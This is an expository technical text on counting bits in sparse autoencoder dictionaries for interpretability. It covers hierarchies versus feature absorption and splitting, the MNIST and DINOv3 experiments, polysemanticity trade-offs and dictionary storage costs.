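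*ISBC* (2026) shows that codes with the same target L0 can need very different numbers of bits to identify a pattern. It converts text embeddings into strings of on/off bits, with a target of six bits on per document. Strings of 8 bits produced 78 different patterns and strings of 32 bits produced 48,371, so identifying a pattern takes up to 6.3 bits in the narrow code and up to 15.6 in the wide one. Engineers who transmit latents between systems have to count the bits that identify them. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), each active latent takes 12 bits for its place in a dictionary of 4,096, plus the bits for its strength.

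### A parent and a child in 17 bits

Suppose a model has 1,024 general features, such as "dog", and each has 128 children, such as "labrador", which makes 131,072 specific features. A hierarchical code uses 10 bits to identify the parent and 7 more to identify one of its children, for a total of 17. A flat list has 132,096 features with no grouping, so identifying the parent and the child separately takes about 17 bits each, or 34 in total. The table adds 7 bits for each strength.

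| Dictionary | Active latents | Names | Strengths | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, parent and child both active | 2 | 34 | 14 | 48 |
| Flat list, child has absorbed the parent | 1 | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Hierarchy, parent and child both active | 2 | 17 | 14 | 31 |

In a flat list, absorption halves the description. In a hierarchy, naming the parent adds nothing, because the child's name already includes it. (The code also has to allow for texts about dogs in general, but a 129th option meaning "no particular breed" raises the 7 bits only to 7.01.)

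The hierarchy still needs 7 more bits than absorption because it also encodes the parent's strength. If the strengths of "dog" and "labrador" vary independently, those bits carry information that a single absorbed latent would lose. If one strength always determines the other, the sender only has to send the first, and the two descriptions are equally long.

Ordinary sparse training doesn't lower the penalty for a child latent when its parent is already active. In the *HiPACE* model, Zhang and colleagues apply the same penalty $\lambda$ to every active latent. They note that once a nested dictionary has fixed the family latent in its smallest level, the only choice left is whether each child's own part justifies the penalty $\lambda$. A penalty based on bits would be lower when the parent is active, in this example 14 bits instead of 24.

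The hierarchy shortens the description only because parent and child features depend on each other. Suppose the 1,024 general features and the 131,072 specific ones occurred independently. Knowing the general feature would then rule out none of the specific ones, and naming one of each would take 10 + 17 = 27 bits, the same as with two unlinked lists.

### Features with unequal frequencies

The calculation above treats all features as equally common. A better code gives common features shorter names. The average cost of sending whether a feature with probability $p$ is present is then its entropy,

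$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to compare dictionaries for animals and birds. The table applies their formulas to dogs, assuming that 10 per cent of texts are about dogs and 2 per cent are about labradors.

| What the sender transmits | Average L0 | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador", each on its own | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Labrador" and "other dog", each on its own | 0.10 | 0.544 |
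| "Dog", then "labrador" only if "dog" is present | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The second row is absorption, and the third is the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchy always takes fewer bits than absorption, while absorption always has the lower L0. But here the hierarchy saves less than half of one per cent over absorption. The hierarchical code mainly removes the extra bits needed to keep a general "dog" latent, which is the difference between the first row and the third.

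They apply the same reasoning to splitting. Suppose a dictionary could represent two features, A and B, either with one latent each or with three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three latents always have a lower L0, but they take fewer bits only if A and B occur together often enough. If each feature occurs on 10 per cent of inputs, the formulas give fewer bits for splitting when the correlation is above about 0.16. A "blue square" latent would therefore save bits if most blue things were square, but not if colour and shape were unrelated.

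In the forum version, Ayonrinde and colleagues call splitting desirable when it adds a natural concept and undesirable when it only recombines existing directions. Their example of undesirable splitting is the set of latents for "P" in different contexts. This example is doubtful, because Bricken and colleagues had found that those latents affect the model's predictions differently. A bit count based on reconstruction error could not settle whether this splitting is desirable, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow the error limit to be set on the model's next-token loss, which would reflect those differences.

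### The dictionary selected for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0, kept those with the same reconstruction error and rounded the strengths to about 5 bits each. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width and L0, whose latents look like pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries needed many active latents, which look like small fragments of digits. Wider dictionaries had latents that look like whole digits from the dataset, and the extra bits needed to identify each active latent outweighed the bits saved by the lower L0.

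They compare this minimum to an earlier Anthropic result. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the dictionaries with the best trade-off between error and total information had exactly as many latents as true factors. The Anthropic researchers wrote that finding the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence for real features.

The MNIST minimum is weaker evidence than that, because nobody knows the true number of features in handwriting. A minimum appears whenever one part of the description length falls with width and another rises. Points on a circle also produce a minimum, although a circle has no atomic features. With one active latent of fixed strength per point, the minimum is at 6 evenly spaced latents for an error limit of 0.1 and at 12 for a limit of 0.025, which takes one more bit per point.

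Ayonrinde and colleagues did not repeat the selection on a language model, where the bits needed to name active latents may do little to limit splitting, because doubling the dictionary's width adds only one bit to each name. For the GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents, a dictionary twice as wide would give a shorter description if it reached the same error with 62 active latents.

### Blocks of directions and merged concepts

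Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model. Their dictionaries group directions into blocks and activate whole blocks, so identifying a block specifies several directions at once. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 directions, of which 32 are active. Specifying the active directions takes about 362 bits. If the directions form 8,192 blocks of four and eight blocks are active, specifying them takes about 89 bits.

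Their bit count also includes the strengths, the remaining error and each input's share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. At the same error, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity they report. The best block size was between two and four dimensions, and blocks with room for 16 used only about three on average. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses a similar count for pieces of a model's weights, in which one name can cover a piece with several dimensions.

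Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, dispute the assumption that an efficient dictionary has one concept per latent. They show that when an SAE has two latents for three concepts, replacing the latent for "square" with one for "blue square" lowers the error if more than half of squares are blue. They also prove that requiring one concept per latent can never make the best description shorter, whether length is measured in bits or in any other way.

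The size of the conflict depends on the measure. Mencattini and colleagues use L0 and leave out the description length of the dictionary, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses the L1 sum. If 90 per cent of blue things are square, a code that exploits this needs only about 0.15 bits to record that a blue thing is square, whereas L0 counts a full extra latent. Counting bits would remove much of the incentive to merge the two concepts, but not the incentive that comes from having too few latents.

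Mencattini and colleagues also evaluated SAEs for Gemma on nine standard quality measures. Among TopK SAEs, when one had both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it scored higher on an automated interpretability test in 89 per cent of cases. They conclude that the test doesn't track purity. But their theorem concerns the best possible dictionaries, and trained SAEs may be far enough from the best to improve in L0, error and purity at once.

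### Different hierarchies with the same length

A shortest description need not be unique. In the dog example, the sender could transmit "labrador" first and "other dog" only if there is no labrador. This also costs 0.541 bits, exactly as much as the hierarchy, because the total doesn't depend on which of two facts comes first:

$$H(A) + H(B \mid A) = H(B) + H(A \mid B)$$

Here $H(B \mid A)$ is the average number of bits needed to send $B$ to someone who already knows $A$. An absorbed dictionary can therefore match the hierarchy if its code uses the fact that its latents never fire together. The same applies to splitting, since "A only", "B only" and "both" carry the same information as A and B. One dictionary gives a shorter description than the other only if some codes are not allowed.

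Ayonrinde and colleagues deliberately restrict the codes to those where people can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. They make an exception for trees, which people can understand one tree at a time. This requirement is reasonable for interpretability, but it comes from the needs of human readers, not from the model.

Several trees can also give equally short descriptions. A code for the years of a century could name the decade and then the last digit, or the reverse. If all years are equally common, both take 6.6 bits. Even a random grouping of the 131,072 specific features into 1,024 equal families would let the sender name a child in 17 bits. But the parents in that grouping would have nothing in common with their children, so they would not help to reconstruct the activations. Blocks have a similar ambiguity, since Fel and colleagues show that rotating the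 directions within a block changes nothing. They therefore treat the space that the block spans as the basic unit.

The error limit also matters. In DINOv3, image classification still works when the reconstruction explains 80 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation needs about 90 per cent. A reader of the forum post asked whether one SAE could be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. The reply was that this is likely if every strength gets the same number of bits, though nobody had tested it rigorously.

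Even a unique answer would describe the activations and not necessarily the model. The forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* uses description length to define "features of the activations", which it distinguishes from the features the model uses. Compressing activations can reveal a regularity in the text that the model's later layers don't use.

### A short code and a long list

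The hierarchy of dogs and breeds shortens the description of each input, but it doesn't shorten the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, a direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions takes 6,144 bits to store. The 132,096 directions in the example would take about 100 megabytes, slightly more than a flat list of the children alone. If the 131,072 specific cases were instead combinations of 1,024 colours and 128 shapes, 1,152 directions would be enough. Those would take less than 1 megabyte to store, and naming a case would still take 17 bits.

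The list could even be endless. Suppose each input contains one feature, and a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank. Naming the feature then takes about 2.4 bits on average, and the 100 most common features cover more than 99 per cent of inputs, although the list never ends. Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem trades dictionary size against features per input, also expect the number of atoms to be very large. (They call the number of features per input the "description length", but it is not a count of bits.)

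Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to store the dictionary, because they become negligible per input when there are enough inputs. If these bits are counted, the best width depends on the amount of text. A latent that saves 10 bits each time it fires must fire 615 times to offset the 6,144 bits needed to store it. To be worth storing, a feature must therefore occur at least once in about 1,600 tokens if the text has a million tokens, but only once in about 1.6 million if it has a billion. With the same falling frequencies, a thousand times more text would justify about 32 times as many latents.

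Training can penalize storage directly. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty based on each dictionary entry's largest activation anywhere in the data. The penalty is zero only for entries that are never active. Such a penalty removes entries that contribute too little, which would often be the rare ones. This is a drawback when checking a model's features for danger, since a dangerous feature may be rare. A hierarchy would let a reviewer start with the 1,024 parents, but a harmless parent such as "chemistry" could still have a child for nerve agents.
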